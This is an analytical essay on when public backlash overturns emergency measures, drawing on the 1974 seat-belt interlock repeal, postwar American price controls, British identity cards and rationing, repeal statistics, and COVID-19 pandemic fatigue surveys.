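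Hu, Tai and Solt (2024), in *Revisiting the Evidence on Thermostatic Response to Democratic Change*, examined how Claassen had coded the answers. His method counted every answer as either for or against democracy, but someone who calls honest elections "somewhat important" could reasonably go into either group. Hu and colleagues compared four rules for sorting the answers, including the mixture Claassen used. They combined these with four ways to treat people who gave no answer: as opponents of democracy, as supporters, as critics of whatever system they live under, or as people to leave out.

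Hu and colleagues ran 16 versions of the same analysis. The version with Claassen's combination reproduced his original result exactly. Most of the others produced a smaller dip in support and a faster recovery. In 11 of the 16, support rose significantly within three decades of an increase in democracy, and Hu and colleagues found no significant decline in any version. Claassen's correction appeared before this critique and addresses only the earlier critique about errors.

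A brief dip may be real, but the evidence is too fragile to count on the public to rally when a government suspends rights. The long-run result suggests that people instead grow attached to the system they live under. Polls on emergency measures need the same caution, because many people have no firm view of a new power and the result can depend on how the pollster counts those people.

### A checklist for later cases

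People cannot turn against a particular measure if they don't know about it. The other conditions make a reaction more likely, or make it easier to establish that one has occurred:

1. People can learn that the measure exists and roughly whether it is growing.
2. A major party regularly opposes it, so that people who ignore the details can still tell where policy is going.
3. The amount people want has not risen to match the amount they have.
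4. People object to the measure itself, and not only to the size of government.
5. The objection extends beyond the group that the measure affects most.
6. The change in opinion still appears when pollsters word the question differently or count the "don't knows" another way.

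## When does backlash overturn a policy, and how long does it take?

A shift in opinion can meet all six of those conditions and still leave a measure in force if the people who want it changed won't act. Suppose that 60% of adults want an emergency power cut back somewhat, but none of them would write a letter or change their vote over it. A minister could safely ignore that majority. Now suppose that only 5% of adults object to a second measure, but half of them call their representative, pay a lawyer or turn up at meetings. The second measure is probably in more danger.

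The thermostatic model describes many people moderately wanting less of a policy, whereas a backlash involves open resistance that others notice. Surveys are good at detecting a thermostatic shift but can miss a backlash, because net support counts each respondent once, however angry that person is.

### Fourteen months of the seat-belt interlock

In the early 1970s the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety agency, wanted more people to wear seat belts. Only 11% to 14% did, according to NHTSA figures that the Marist Poll cites. Some cars already had a reminder system, but drivers defeated it by buckling the belt behind them or knotting it so that it stayed out.

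NHTSA next required an ignition interlock in every passenger vehicle of the 1974 model year, effective 15 August 1973. According to the National Academies' *Buckling Up* (2004), the car would start only if the driver was seated and the belts were either latched or pulled out by more than four inches. A warning also sounded if anyone unfastened a belt during the trip.

People wore seat belts more often in cars with the interlock than in cars with a reminder or with nothing, but many drivers hated it. According to the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, Congress received more letters complaining about the interlock than about the "Saturday Night Massacre", when President Nixon had the prosecutor investigating him fired. Congress then banned NHTSA from requiring either the interlock or a continuous buzzer, and limited the warning sound to eight seconds. President Ford approved the law on 27 October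 1974.

The feedback delay was just over 14 months, about a tenth of the time that Britain took to end compulsory identity cards. Several things made such speed possible. Owners of the new cars met the interlock every time they drove, and they knew that the federal government was responsible. Reversal caused almost no disruption, since drivers could still start their cars and fasten their belts without the interlock. Few people, if any, depended on the device for a living. Congress also had a suitable bill available, the *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974*, which members had other reasons to pass because it authorised two years of road safety funding and set standards for school buses.

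People objected to being forced by a machine to buckle up, so politicians could give in to them and still praise seat belts. Ford (1974), in his *Statement on Signing the Motor Vehicle and School bus Safety Amendments*, told Americans that safety restraints save lives and gave his "strongest recommendation" that they buckle up.

The reversal also lasted much longer than the anger. The National Academies reported that thirty years later, the 1974 law still barred NHTSA from requiring such technologies. By then, 75% of Americans wore seat belts, compared with 90% to 95% of people in Canada and Australia. A brief backlash can therefore restrict an agency for a generation, even after most people have come to accept the agency's aim.

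Vogel (2008), in *When Consumers Oppose Consumer Protection*, describes the interlock as one of four cases in which American consumers defeated a health or safety rule without business leading the opposition. He chose the four because the opposition succeeded, so they show that ordinary users can force a technology out quickly, but not how often users try and fail.

### Motive, means and opportunity

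Patashnik (2023), in *Countermobilization*, argues that policies provoke backlash when they impose losses on people, overreach, or challenge arrangements to which people are strongly attached. The seat-belt interlock arguably did all three. Drivers lost a convenience, the government intervened in a private act, and most Americans had never been in the habit of buckling up.

In Patashnik's theory, backlash requires a motive, means and an opportunity, according to SoRelle's (2025) review of his book. A grievance gives opponents the motive. The means are resources that let them keep up a fight, such as money, members and organisation. The opportunity is an official or institution they can persuade. The United States offers many opportunities, because a group that loses in Congress can try the courts or a state legislature.

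The theory also has to explain why some policies provoke no backlash. Patashnik's examples include the deregulation of air traffic control, the extension of welfare benefits to people with convictions for drug felonies, and the rescue of savings and loan associations (American mortgage lenders, which failed in large numbers in the 1980s). The savings and loan rescue is especially relevant here because it was a crisis measure. Its large cost was spread thinly over all taxpayers, so no particular group had a strong reason to organise. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the Wall Street bailouts about 20 years later, in 2008, also spread their cost over all taxpayers, and Patashnik lists the populist reaction to them among his examples of backlash. The theory can explain each outcome afterwards, but it would have been difficult to predict either one from it.

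SoRelle also objects that Patashnik's definition of backlash is too broad. It includes patients who organised against the costs of managed-care health insurance, and she doubts that calling this backlash adds anything to existing theories of how people respond to costs and benefits. She suggests keeping the word for people who feel they are losing status. Her example is the resistance in North Carolina to protection for transgender people, where the opponents stood to lose no money or services.

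For crisis measures the wider definition is more useful, because an organised group that stands to lose money can overturn an emergency rule as effectively as one that feels slighted. But her distinction still affects predictions. The government can often satisfy people who object to a measure's cost by offering a subsidy or an exemption. People who feel demoted, as members of a profession might after a machine takes over their work, are likely to be harder to satisfy.

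### What 1,932 newspaper articles can show

Patashnik tracked how common backlash has become by coding 1,932 New York Times articles on domestic policy from 1960 to 2019 that mentioned the word. The five years with the most articles were 1964 (171), 1966 (131), 2017 (102), 2016 (98) and 2019 (67). In the 1960s the articles were largely about civil rights, but by the 2010s they also covered subjects such as health care, trade and immigration. Most of the backlashes they described were conservative. He attributes the spread partly to growing hostility between the parties, cultural change and the growth of government, since a government active in more areas gives more people something to resist.

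The count roughly measures how often one newspaper used the word "backlash". A single long dispute can produce dozens of articles, and a trade association's successful revolt may produce none that use the word. Journalists may also have come to use the term more readily, and some articles presumably reported fears of a backlash that never came. Most importantly, the count can't show how likely a new measure is to provoke a backlash, because that would require knowing how many measures passed quietly, and newspapers seldom write about those.

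Nor do the figures measure reversals. Patashnik himself says that backlashes don't always lead to them and that dismantling existing programmes remains difficult.

### How a policy loses its supporters

The interlock met resistance almost at once. Other policies start with adequate support but lose it through their own effects. Political scientists call this self-undermining feedback, and Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver distinguish three ways it can happen.

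In the first case, a policy imposes unforeseen losses on a group that is already organised. Suppose a health ministry caps the price of masks during an epidemic. The cap works well until the cost of cloth rises and pharmacists start to lose money on each sale. Their association already has a lobbyist, so the minister hears about it within weeks. Customers who find the shelves empty may be just as badly off, but they have no association, so the minister may hear from them much later.

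The second depends on politicians and on loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Politicians who want to end a policy draw attention to what it has taken away. President Obama's health reform, the Affordable Care Act, made this easy. Patashnik said in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that some people soon lost insurance plans that did not meet the new rules, while several of the main benefits started only three or four years after the law passed.

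Loss aversion helps a policy's opponents at first, but it can later protect the policy. Once people have received a benefit for some years, they see its removal as a loss, and the politicians who want to abolish it become the ones who threaten voters.

Jacobs and Weaver's third mechanism is a wider range of alternatives. People may put up with a policy they dislike because they know of nothing better, then abandon it when a workable substitute appears. After an emergency, one obvious alternative is usually to go back to what people did before. Drivers in 1974 could immediately return to the old way of starting a car. Where no human fallback remains, discontent with a contractor might only lead to its replacement by another.

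Jacobs and Weaver illustrate how a policy can lose support, but they did not measure how often this happens. Most research on policy feedback has examined the opposite process, in which a policy builds its own support. A standard example is the pensions for Union veterans that the United States introduced during the Civil War. As Congress made them more generous, the veterans' association, the Grand Army of the Republic, gained members and set up a committee in Washington to lobby for more. The Bureau of Pensions grew into one of the largest federal agencies and had its own interest in expansion.

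### The backlash that researchers could not find

Gay rights would seem likely to provoke a backlash in public opinion. Before the Supreme Court ruled on same-sex marriage in 2015, commentators on both sides warned that the court might enrage the public by moving too fast. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, one of the court's liberals, publicly shared this worry.

Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2016) tested the prediction in *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes*. They surveyed more than 2,400 people in early June 2013, according to the UCI News article *Political science study co-authored by UCI debunks idea of public opinion backlash*. The survey measured opinion just before the event that was supposed to provoke the public, the court's decisions in favour of gay rights in two cases on 26 June. The researchers also ran online experiments, which make it possible to show randomly chosen people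 news of a gain for gay rights and compare their answers with everyone else's.

In *Granting gay rights does not lead to public opinion backlash*, Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2016) found no backlash, even among evangelical Christians, the group in which one would most expect it.

This is compatible with Patashnik's inclusion of same-sex marriage in his list of backlashes, because the two sides define the word differently. In their book *Elite-Led Mobilization and Gay Rights*, Bishin and colleagues define backlash as a sharply negative and enduring change in mass opinion. Patashnik means resistance that people notice, which doesn't require a change in average opinion. Opponents of gay marriage could organise, raise money and win votes in state legislatures while public opinion stayed the same. Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2020) similarly argue in *Elite Mobilization* that leaders who already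 opposed gay rights mobilised against each advance, and that the media mistook their activity for a mass revolt.

It is debatable how far the result applies to emergency powers. Americans' underlying views on equality for gay people were moving steadily in one direction, so a reaction against it had to overcome a strong trend. A survey taken within weeks of an event also can't detect resentment that takes years to build. The finding does weaken the common argument that protests, angry broadcasts and headlines about a backlash show that the public has turned against a policy, since sometimes a few thousand committed people have just become more active.

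An organised minority can overturn a measure that most people accept, so steady polls don't mean the measure is safe. But if backlash depends on leaders and organisations, it may not appear when no leader sees an advantage in it, however much people complain.

### How often Congress undoes its own work

Governments end programmes more often than their reputation for permanence suggests. Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, followed American federal programmes after they were created and found that Congress commonly restructured or terminated them. Patashnik gave the main figures in his Niskanen Center interview. In each of a programme's first ten years, there is a 4% to 5% chance that Congress will alter or end it, and a 1% chance that Congress will end it outright. After 20 years, about 15% of programmes have ended. Those that survive the first decade or so are much more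 likely to continue unchanged.

If the annual risks stayed constant, 34% to 40% of programmes would be changed or ended within ten years, but only about 10% would be ended. About 3% would be ended within three years, when memories of a crisis are still fresh.

Major laws are repealed even less often, at least in absolute numbers. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, searched for every major repeal by Congress between 1877 and 2012 and found 89, or about one every 18 months. The repeals included the end of the Chinese Exclusion Acts in the 1940s and of several New Deal statutes in the 1990s.

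Both sets of figures mix reversals that the public demanded with others that had little to do with public demand, such as ending a programme that had finished its job. They also cover all kinds of laws, and emergency laws may be different. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) note in *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws*, a summary of their results, that Congress has often repealed wartime laws soon after the war ended, as with most of the controls it lifted in 1946. The 3% figure is therefore probably too low for a measure that everyone regards as temporary, but it may be about right for one that officials have begun to treat as a normal part of government.

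### Opponents have to wait for power

The best predictor of repeal is who controls Congress. Berry and colleagues argue that a Congress is most likely to cut or end programmes created by a Congress with a substantially different party make-up. Ragusa and Birkhead found that repeals were most likely when the majority party was united and had recently returned from a long time in the minority, and that each condition strengthened the other's effect. Republicans met both conditions in 1995, after decades as the supposedly permanent minority in Congress. In their model, a one-standard-deviation increase in unity roughly triples the probability of a repeal for a party in that position (a 208% increase). For a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade, greater unity made no difference. Few elections return a party to the majority after so long, so the exact size of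 the effect is uncertain.

The chance of repeal also depends on who voted for the original law. Patashnik cites Ragusa and Birkhead's finding that a law passed by the whole majority party alone is more likely to be repealed than one passed with half of each party, even if the vote totals are similar. Emergency laws often pass with support from both parties, which then share the blame, so neither can easily campaign against the law.

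How soon backlash can overturn a policy depends heavily on the electoral calendar. Democrats passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010, for example, and Republicans won the House of Representatives that November on a promise to repeal it. The two Congresses from 2013 to 2016 held more than 50 votes on repeal, but Obama was still president and could veto any bill that reached him. Republicans did not control both chambers and the presidency until 2017, seven years after the law passed.

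By then millions of people had health insurance through Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, which the law had expanded. Hospitals, insurers and many state governors also had a stake in it. Ragusa and Birkhead add in their book *Congress in Reverse* that Republicans disagreed on what to do. The attempt at full repeal failed, but opponents removed some parts, including the requirement to buy insurance and a tax on expensive health plans, which had few defenders.

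Ragusa and Birkhead find that the risk of a law being overturned rises for about a decade after it passes, then declines. In the first years, the people who passed the law are often still in office and can protect it. Later, its opponents have a better chance of overturning it, but eventually too many people depend on it. Backlash is therefore most likely to succeed between these early and late stages, but opponents can't choose when they will win an election.

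Popular anger also needs to last to overturn a policy. *Intensity, Geography, and Time* (Mayhew and Yan, 2025) examines the three largest campaigns since 1900 to repeal an American domestic policy, only one of which achieved full repeal. The table compares them with the interlock.

| Measure | Start | Outcome | Feedback delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt interlock | 1973 | Congress banned the requirement in 1974 | 14 months |
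| Requirement to buy health insurance | 2010 | Congress repealed it in 2017 | 7 years |
| Prohibition of alcohol | 1919 | States and Congress repealed it in 1933 | 14 years |
| Affordable Care Act as a whole | 2010 | Repeal failed in 2017 | None so far |
| Section 14b of the Taft–Hartley Act, which lets states ban compulsory union membership | 1947 | Repeal failed, although Democratic platforms attacked the act nine times | None so far |

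Prohibition is the closest of these to a crisis expansion. Campaigners had wanted it for years, but Mayhew and Yan attribute its success to the First World War. They describe a general pattern in which a crisis lets politicians pass measures that would fail in normal times, and regret sets in when the crisis ends. This resembles what the thermostatic model predicts. But the war ended in 1918, and national Prohibition lasted until 1933. About three dozen members of Congress had warned from the start that nobody could enforce it, yet opposition grew only gradually through the 1920s before soaring in the early 1930s, during the Depression. The Depression may have done as much to end Prohibition as regret after the war did.

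Prohibition's supporters had written it into the Constitution, so opponents needed two-thirds of both chambers and three-quarters of the states to repeal it. A measure's legal form can delay its repeal by years, even when the public opposes it.

Measures that attract little attention, such as some administrative changes, may last longest. *How long do policy changes matter*, a study of referendums, puts the half-life of a policy at about 50 years and finds that the risk of losing it drops sharply after the first few decades. Policies that drew more interest after the vote were less persistent, though the effect was modest.

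### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause can limit the delay because the law expires unless its supporters get a renewal through the House and the Senate and past the president. Without a sunset clause, opponents must get a repeal through the same steps to end the law.

A sunset clause can make a measure much more likely to end, even if nobody's opinion changes. Suppose the two chambers of the legislature and the president are each as likely to favour the measure as to oppose it, and that they decide independently. A permanent law is repealed only if all three oppose it, which has a 12.5% chance of happening. With a sunset clause, the measure survives only if all three favour it, so it has an 87.5% chance of ending. In reality the three don't decide independently, and a president's veto can be overridden, so the gap is smaller. In a parliamentary system, where the government usually commands a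 majority, it may be much smaller.

Renewal is easy, however, when the people who benefit from a measure are organised. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that if Democrats had to put an expiry date on some of their new social programmes, they should choose the ones most likely to win a strong following. His example was dental care under Medicare, the health insurance scheme for older Americans. He expected that even a Republican Congress would come under heavy pressure to continue it.

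Emergency powers seldom have a large group of beneficiaries, such as pensioners, to defend them, but a police force or ministry may say it can't manage without them. Congress several times extended the provision that the NSA used to collect telephone records in bulk, while few people knew how the agency was using it. By the 2015 deadline, which helped to end the bulk collection, opponents knew what they were voting on and had organised beforehand.

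## Why were most wartime controls repealed?

A deadline, a court ruling and a change in public opinion all helped to end the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records. Wartime controls have usually ended for a similar mixture of reasons. The threat ended, the public turned against the controls, organised interests pushed for repeal, or the legal authority expired, and several of these often happened within months of each other.

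The repeals after the two world wars support the claim that the public reverses crisis measures only if public opinion helped cause those repeals.

### The War Industries Board, 1917–1918

The United States created the War Industries Board in July 1917 to organise industry for the war. The Board decided which orders came first, fixed prices and standardised products. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, it often had to negotiate with companies instead of directing them, even after it gained more authority in 1918.

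The armistice came on 11 November 1918. The government cancelled contracts, materials stopped being scarce, and the Board lifted its restrictions at once, according to *Accept Baruch's Resignation from the War Board*, a press report from that December. The chairman, Bernard Baruch, called the Board "only a war-making body" in his resignation letter, *Bernard M. Baruch to Woodrow Wilson*, and suggested closing it on 1 January 1919, partly to save money. President Wilson agreed.

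The whole process took about seven weeks, which left little time for the public to react. There was also little need for a reaction, because the Board's work had vanished and its head wanted to leave. Many of the people who ran the Board were businessmen who presumably had careers to return to, so few of them needed it to continue. The episode fits the claim that crisis measures get reversed, but it does not support the claim that the public reverses them.

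Some of the Board's work also continued. In his reply, *Woodrow Wilson to Bernard M. Baruch*, the president approved of moving the activities he thought the government should keep into permanent departments. The government had taken over the railways during the war and returned them to their owners only in 1920, under stronger regulation than before. A government can give up an emergency power and still have more control than it had before the emergency.

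### American price control, 1945–1946

The Second World War is a better test because pollsters were by then asking Americans about the controls. The Office of Price Administration (OPA) set maximum prices, or ceilings, and ran rationing. *The Quarter's Polls* (Jackson, 1946) collected results from several polling organisations, including Gallup's. In August 1945, the month Japan surrendered, 74% of Americans disapproved of removing all price ceilings immediately and 16% approved. In October, 72% disapproved and 21% approved.

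Support for keeping both wage and price controls fell further, from 77% to 67%. The share with no opinion rose from 5% to 12%, while the share who wanted to end both controls rose only from 18% to 21%. The end of the war had weakened support for controls slightly, and opponents were still a small minority.

These questions probably overstate how much people liked the system, because anyone who wanted to remove half of the ceilings, or all of them by the following summer, could disapprove of removing "all" of them "now".

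The OPA needed a new law to continue after June 1946. Congress passed one on 28 June, but President Truman vetoed it as worse than no control at all. The Senate could have temporarily extended the old law, but only by unanimous consent. Senator O'Daniel of Texas objected, Time magazine reported, and the controls lapsed.

The country then had no price or rent control for 25 days, according to the OPA's *Eighteenth Quarterly Report for the Period Ended June 30, 1946*. Sensitive prices in primary markets had already risen 4.4% in the three months before the lapse, compared with 7.7% in the previous 34 months. That is about 1.5% a month, more than six times the earlier rate.

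Both sides claimed public support. The White House said that telegrams were running 50 to 1 in favour of the president's action. Congressman George Schwabe, who had held a referendum in his own district, reported a majority against extending the OPA (Schwabe (1946), in *Public Opinion on the O.P.A*). Both figures are weak evidence of national opinion, because people who send telegrams just after a presidential appeal don't represent the country well, and neither does a single district.

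In late July, Truman revived the controls by signing a revised law "with reluctance", as Time put it. Under the law (FRASER, 1946), general control was to end by 30 June 1947. By April 1947, the president had to tell Congress which goods would still be scarce enough to need control after that date.

### The meat shortage

Meat was plentiful in July and August, when it had no price ceiling, and scarce in September, after the ceiling returned. Truman acknowledged that people would naturally blame price control, but he called this reasoning "wholly wrong", according to Time's *The Politics of Meat*. He said farmers had rushed cattle to slaughter in the summer to get the high prices, including many animals that they would normally have fattened further and sold in September and October.

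The Spectator (1946), a British weekly, reported that meat-packers and farmers were hoarding meat in freezing plants and refusing deliveries, using the summer slaughter as an excuse. It said they hoped the public would blame the government and elect a Congress hostile to price control.

The prospect of decontrol gave sellers a reason to wait, which can make a control unworkable before it ends. For example, a packer who can sell a side of beef for $50 under the ceiling, but expects $65 when the ceiling is lifted in two months, gains 30% by waiting, less the cost of storage. If enough packers wait, the shops run out, customers complain, and the government comes under more pressure to remove the ceiling, which makes waiting even more attractive.

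Within Truman's own party, the executive committee of the Democratic National Committee called on 26 September for ways to increase the meat supply. Truman told reporters that lifting price control would not help, according to a transcript from the Truman Library (1946). In October, less than four weeks before the congressional elections, Time reported a Gallup poll in which 53% of Americans wanted price controls taken off meat.

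On 14 October Truman gave in and lifted price controls on meat. He blamed the decision on selfish men who had encouraged sellers "to gamble on the destruction of price control", *The Charlotte News* reported the next day. Cars, furniture, household appliances, basic clothing and building materials remained under price control.

Despite Truman's concession, Gallup (1946), in *Greatest GOP sweep since '20s indicated in voting tomorrow*, put the Republicans ahead by 58% to 42% on the eve of the vote. A year earlier, the Democrats had led by 53% to 47% in a poll that Jackson records. The Republicans won both chambers of Congress, and on 9 November Truman ended all wage controls and all price controls except those on sugar, rice and rents.

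### Did people turn against controls or against shortages?

*The 1946 Voter Revolt Against Government Regulation* (Anderson 1991) interprets the Democrats' defeat that year as a vote against regulation. The result is compatible with that, but voters had other complaints. When Gallup asked Americans in October 1945 to name the most important problem of the coming year, 42% named jobs, 32% named strikes and labour troubles, and only 2% named food shortages. People who voted against the Democrats a year later may have been reacting to strikes or to Truman.

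The polls on controls themselves are more informative, but the 1945 question covered every price ceiling, while the 1946 question covered only meat. In both years, the same person could have wanted to end controls on meat and keep them on everything else. So we can't say that support for price control fell from 72% to less than half.

The timing favours shortages as the explanation. Most people still backed the controls after the victory over Japan, when they could no longer be justified as a war measure. People then saw that shops had meat when there was no price ceiling but ran out when there was one, and many seem to have judged the control by whether they could buy meat. Even then, just weeks before an election, only a narrow majority wanted the ceiling on meat removed.

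Rent control also fits this explanation. Truman kept it because housing was "desperately short", according to his statement of 9 November in the Truman Library. Price controls on meat frustrated nearly every household once meat ran short. Rent control hurt people looking for a home, but millions of tenants already had one and would have faced higher rents if it were repealed.

Black-market buying makes the polls harder to interpret. Time magazine listed consumers who used the black market among those who had helped to bring down the OPA. A shopper could tell Gallup's interviewer that the government should hold prices down and then illegally pay her butcher extra. Each such purchase weakened the controls, even though she might have voted to keep them.

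Organised interests were divided over controls. The chairman of General Electric wanted prices kept down, and the department store Macy's bought newspaper space to argue for keeping the OPA, as Time's *The Voice of Reuben* reported. Truman said that industry had sought an end to price controls while labour had pressed for an end to wage controls. Meat sellers had more leverage than either, because they could create the shortage that people complained about.

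In 1946, sellers helped to create the public discontent that politicians then answered, so public opinion and organised pressure were not separate causes of repeal. The thermostatic model does not account for this, because people were reacting both to the policy and to what its opponents did to make it fail.

Public opinion may also have affected when controls ended more than whether they ended. General control was due to end by 30 June 1947 anyway, less than eight months after Truman ended it. Congress could have extended it again, so the election may have mattered more than that short gap suggests. But *Decontrol in U.S.A* (1946), an editorial in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, suggested that Truman might have made the same decision even if his party had won.

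### British identity cards after the war

Britain's wartime identity card law had no expiry date, so its opponents needed a court to find that it had ended or a government willing to end it.

Harry Willcock, a Liberal, tried the first route. Constable Muckle stopped him for speeding and asked for his identity card, as standing orders required him to do with every driver he stopped. Willcock refused to show it. The magistrates convicted him but gave him an absolute discharge, meaning no punishment. He appealed, arguing that the emergency behind the 1939 Act had passed.

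The High Court rejected this argument on 26 June 1951. In *Clarence Henry Willcock v Muckle*, it held that the Act was still in force after nearly six years of peace because the government had never issued the formal order that would end it. The Lord Chief Justice added that demanding the card for its own sake tended "to turn law-abiding subjects into lawbreakers" (quoted in the Adam Smith Institute's *The abolition of Identity Cards*).

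Willcock lost, but within a week, by 2 July, the head of London's police had ordered officers to demand cards only when absolutely necessary, for instance if they suspected a serious crime or a deserter (Hansard (1951)). Egan credits the case with preparing the way for abolition, which is plausible, though the Labour government still defended the cards afterwards.

In August the Minister of Health, Hilary Marquand, listed the uses of identity cards, according to Hansard (1951). They included security, military call-up, food rationing, the National Health Service and family allowances. A card also helped its holder to withdraw Post Office savings or get a passport. Hardly any of these uses had to do with the emergency of 1939. The register had acquired the "parasitic vitality" that its planners wanted, but each new use also gave people another occasion when they had to show a card.

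It is uncertain how many people objected to identity cards. According to Hansard's *Identity Cards*, the MP Marcus Lipton told Marquand that the cards' growing range of uses had "aroused public antagonism". Statewatch's *Identity cards in the UK* reports that Aneurin Bevan had attacked the requirement from the government benches in 1947. But an MP's claim about public opinion is weaker evidence than a poll, particularly when the MP wants the policy changed.

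The Conservatives won the election of October 1951, but on 15 November Harry Crookshank, the new Minister of Health, said only that the government would review the matter carefully (Hansard (1951)). He ended the cards three months later, although food rationing, one of the uses on Marquand's list, would continue for more than two years. His written statement in Hansard explained that departments could get much of the same information from National Insurance records. The government could therefore relieve the public of a burden without losing much information, which probably made the concession easier.

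### British food rationing

Many Britons were dissatisfied with the food supply from the start of the peace, but they did not immediately hold this against the government. In November 1945, half of respondents to a British Gallup poll recorded by Jackson said they were not getting enough food to work efficiently, while 47% said they were. In a poll published the same month, 66% approved of Clement Attlee as prime minister.

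Conservatives worked to link rationing to socialism. When the government rationed bread in 1946, which it had avoided doing during the war, Winston Churchill told voters at a by-election that "Socialism means queueing". Labour won that week's by-elections, but by narrower margins, as Time reported. The Conservative manifesto for the 1950 election urged an end to rationing and blamed it on socialism and incompetence, according to the Bodleian Libraries' *On this day in 1954* (2011). Voters who knew nothing about world food supplies could now take their view of rationing from a party.

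Labour narrowly won in 1950 and lost in 1951. The historian Ina Zweiniger-Bargielowska argues that housewives' anger at rationing, which the Conservatives exploited, contributed materially to the 1951 defeat. Singleton (2000), reviewing her book *Austerity in Britain*, calls this her principal conclusion. This is a weaker claim than saying the public voted rationing out. Labour received nearly a quarter of a million more votes in 1951 than the Conservatives, who still won a majority of 17 seats, helped by a fall in the number of Liberal candidates.

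The change of government did not end rationing quickly either. The Conservatives had campaigned against it, but they phased it out as supplies recovered. Meat was the last food to come off the ration, on 4 July 1954, more than two and a half years after the election. Ending rationing while food was still short would have meant higher prices or emptier shops, and ministers would have had to answer for either.

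### What each cause contributed

The table separates the four causes. Its entries on opinion are the least certain, especially for identity cards.

| Control | Threat ended | Opinion turned | Organised interests pushed | Legal authority expired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War Industries Board | Yes, and its work disappeared | No sign of it | Little need to | No, the president closed it |
| American price control | Yes, but most people still wanted controls | Yes on meat, during the shortage | Yes, especially meat sellers | Yes, for 25 days in 1946, with another end date in 1947 |
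| British identity cards | Yes, more than six years before abolition | MPs said so | A few MPs and Willcock, but no large industry | No, the government had to act |
| British food rationing | Yes, but food stayed scarce | Anger at shortages, which the Conservatives used | Yes, mainly the Conservative Party | Not the deciding factor |

The end of the war removed the original justification in all four cases, but only the War Industries Board closed promptly. The other three controls had gained peacetime uses. Price control held back inflation, identity cards helped departments keep records, and rationing shared out scarce food. Public opinion mattered most where a party competing for office took up public complaints about the controls. In Britain that took years, because the governing party had no deadline for deciding whether to keep them.

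### The objection from spending and taxes

Neither federal spending nor taxes returned to their pre-war share of the American economy, so a list of repealed controls can make the reversal look more complete than it was. Writers who think that crises ratchet government upward look at its size rather than at which controls survived.

Federal spending at first fell almost to its pre-war share of GDP. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Federal Net Outlays as Percent of Gross Domestic Product* (2013) shows that the federal government spent 9.2% of GDP in 1940, 40.7% in 1944 and 10.8% in 1948. About 95% of the wartime increase had disappeared within three years of the victory. But spending then rose to 14.2% in 1950 and 18.4% in 1952, during the Korean War, and it has never since been below 13%. Most of the lasting growth came after the post-war cuts, so the Second World War can't be its only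 cause.

The First World War left a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Federal spending rose from 1.4% of GDP in 1916 to 23.6% in 1919, then fell to 3.0% by 1927, according to *Federal spending as a percent of GDP*, from Senator Ron Johnson's office. The 1927 share was about one and a half times the prewar norm of roughly 2%, which is a better baseline than 1916, an unusually low year.

Taxes support the objection better. The federal budget's *Summary of Receipts, Outlays, and Surpluses or Deficits*, which uses older estimates of GDP, puts federal receipts at 6.9% of GDP in 1940 and 21.7% in 1944. The same series in GovInfo still puts them at 16.8% in 1948, so only a third of the wartime increase had gone. The government ran a surplus of 4.8% of GDP that year.

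The public did not demand a return to pre-war taxes either. In November 1945 Gallup asked about a plan that would exempt many low-income families from income tax and cut everyone else's by about 10%. 52% of Americans thought this was enough for the time being, and 31% wanted deeper cuts. People may have come to accept higher taxes, or they may have thought that a country with war debts could not afford deeper cuts.

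So the objection refutes the idea that government shrinks back to its old size once a crisis is over. But governments did give up most of the powers they had used to control what people could buy, charge or carry.

### How long repeal took

The table counts from the end of the fighting, in November 1918 or August 1945. The feedback delay is longer because it starts with the expansion, and for British food rationing it was 14 years. Rationing probably caused more public anger than identity cards did, but it lasted longer because the government could abolish the cards sooner than it could increase the meat supply.

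| Control | Repeal | Delay after the war | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| War Industries Board | 1 January 1919 | 7 weeks | Some activities, in permanent departments |
| Federal operation of the railways | 1920 | More than a year | Stronger regulation |
| American price ceilings on meat | 14 October 1946 | 14 months | Ceilings on many other goods, for a few weeks |
| Most other American price and wage controls | 9 November 1946 | 15 months | Controls on rents, sugar and rice |
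| British identity cards | 21 February 1952 | 6 years 6 months | The numbers, in the National Health Service |
| British food rationing | 4 July 1954 | Nearly 9 years | No food rationing |

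## How did pandemic measures end, and which survived?

Pollsters asked about wartime price control and rationing only occasionally, so nobody can trace month by month how people tired of these measures. The record for the COVID-19 pandemic is much fuller because researchers surveyed people repeatedly as governments tightened and loosened the rules.

### Fatigue in eight countries

For *Pandemic fatigue fueled political discontent during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jørgensen, Bor and colleagues (2022) surveyed about 500 adults once or twice a month in each of Denmark, France, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Sweden, Britain and the United States. They collected 49,116 responses between September 2020 and July 2021. They measured fatigue by how strongly people agreed that they could not keep up with the restrictions for much longer, so someone who broke the rules because they did not fear the virus would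 not count as fatigued. Lonely people were much more likely to report fatigue.

Pandemic fatigue, measured on a 100-point scale, rose by about 5.8 points every six months, even when the rules and the death toll stayed the same. It also rose by 3.3 points when a government tightened its rules by 25.5 points on a 100-point index of closures, curfews and travel limits. It fell by 2.2 points when daily deaths rose by 10.4 per million people, though the plausible range for that drop is 0.3 to 3.9 points.

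Suppose a government tightens its rules by 25.5 points just as daily deaths rise by 10.4 per million. The rise in deaths offsets most of the fatigue caused by the stricter rules, so fatigue rises by only 1.1 points. Six months later, deaths have fallen back but the rules are still in force, and fatigue is 9.1 points above where it started (5.8 from the passage of time and 3.3 from the rules). People are most tired of restrictions after the danger has passed, even when the restrictions helped to end it.

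Jørgensen and colleagues also examined whether fatigue makes people turn against the government. They first compared fatigued people with others of similar age, sex, education and income. Then they used a panel, a group surveyed more than once, to see how each person's views changed as their fatigue changed. The table gives the difference in views between the lowest and highest levels of fatigue, again on 100-point scales.

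| Attitude | Difference between people | Change within the same person |
|---|---|---|
| The government's reaction is too extreme | +39.5 | +11.6 |
| Support for protests against pandemic policy | +27.6 | +8.7 |
| Worry about one's democratic rights | +36.2 | +9.3 |
| Belief that the government is hiding important information about the virus | +29.1 | +3.1 |
| Distrust of the government | +14.2 | +3.8 |
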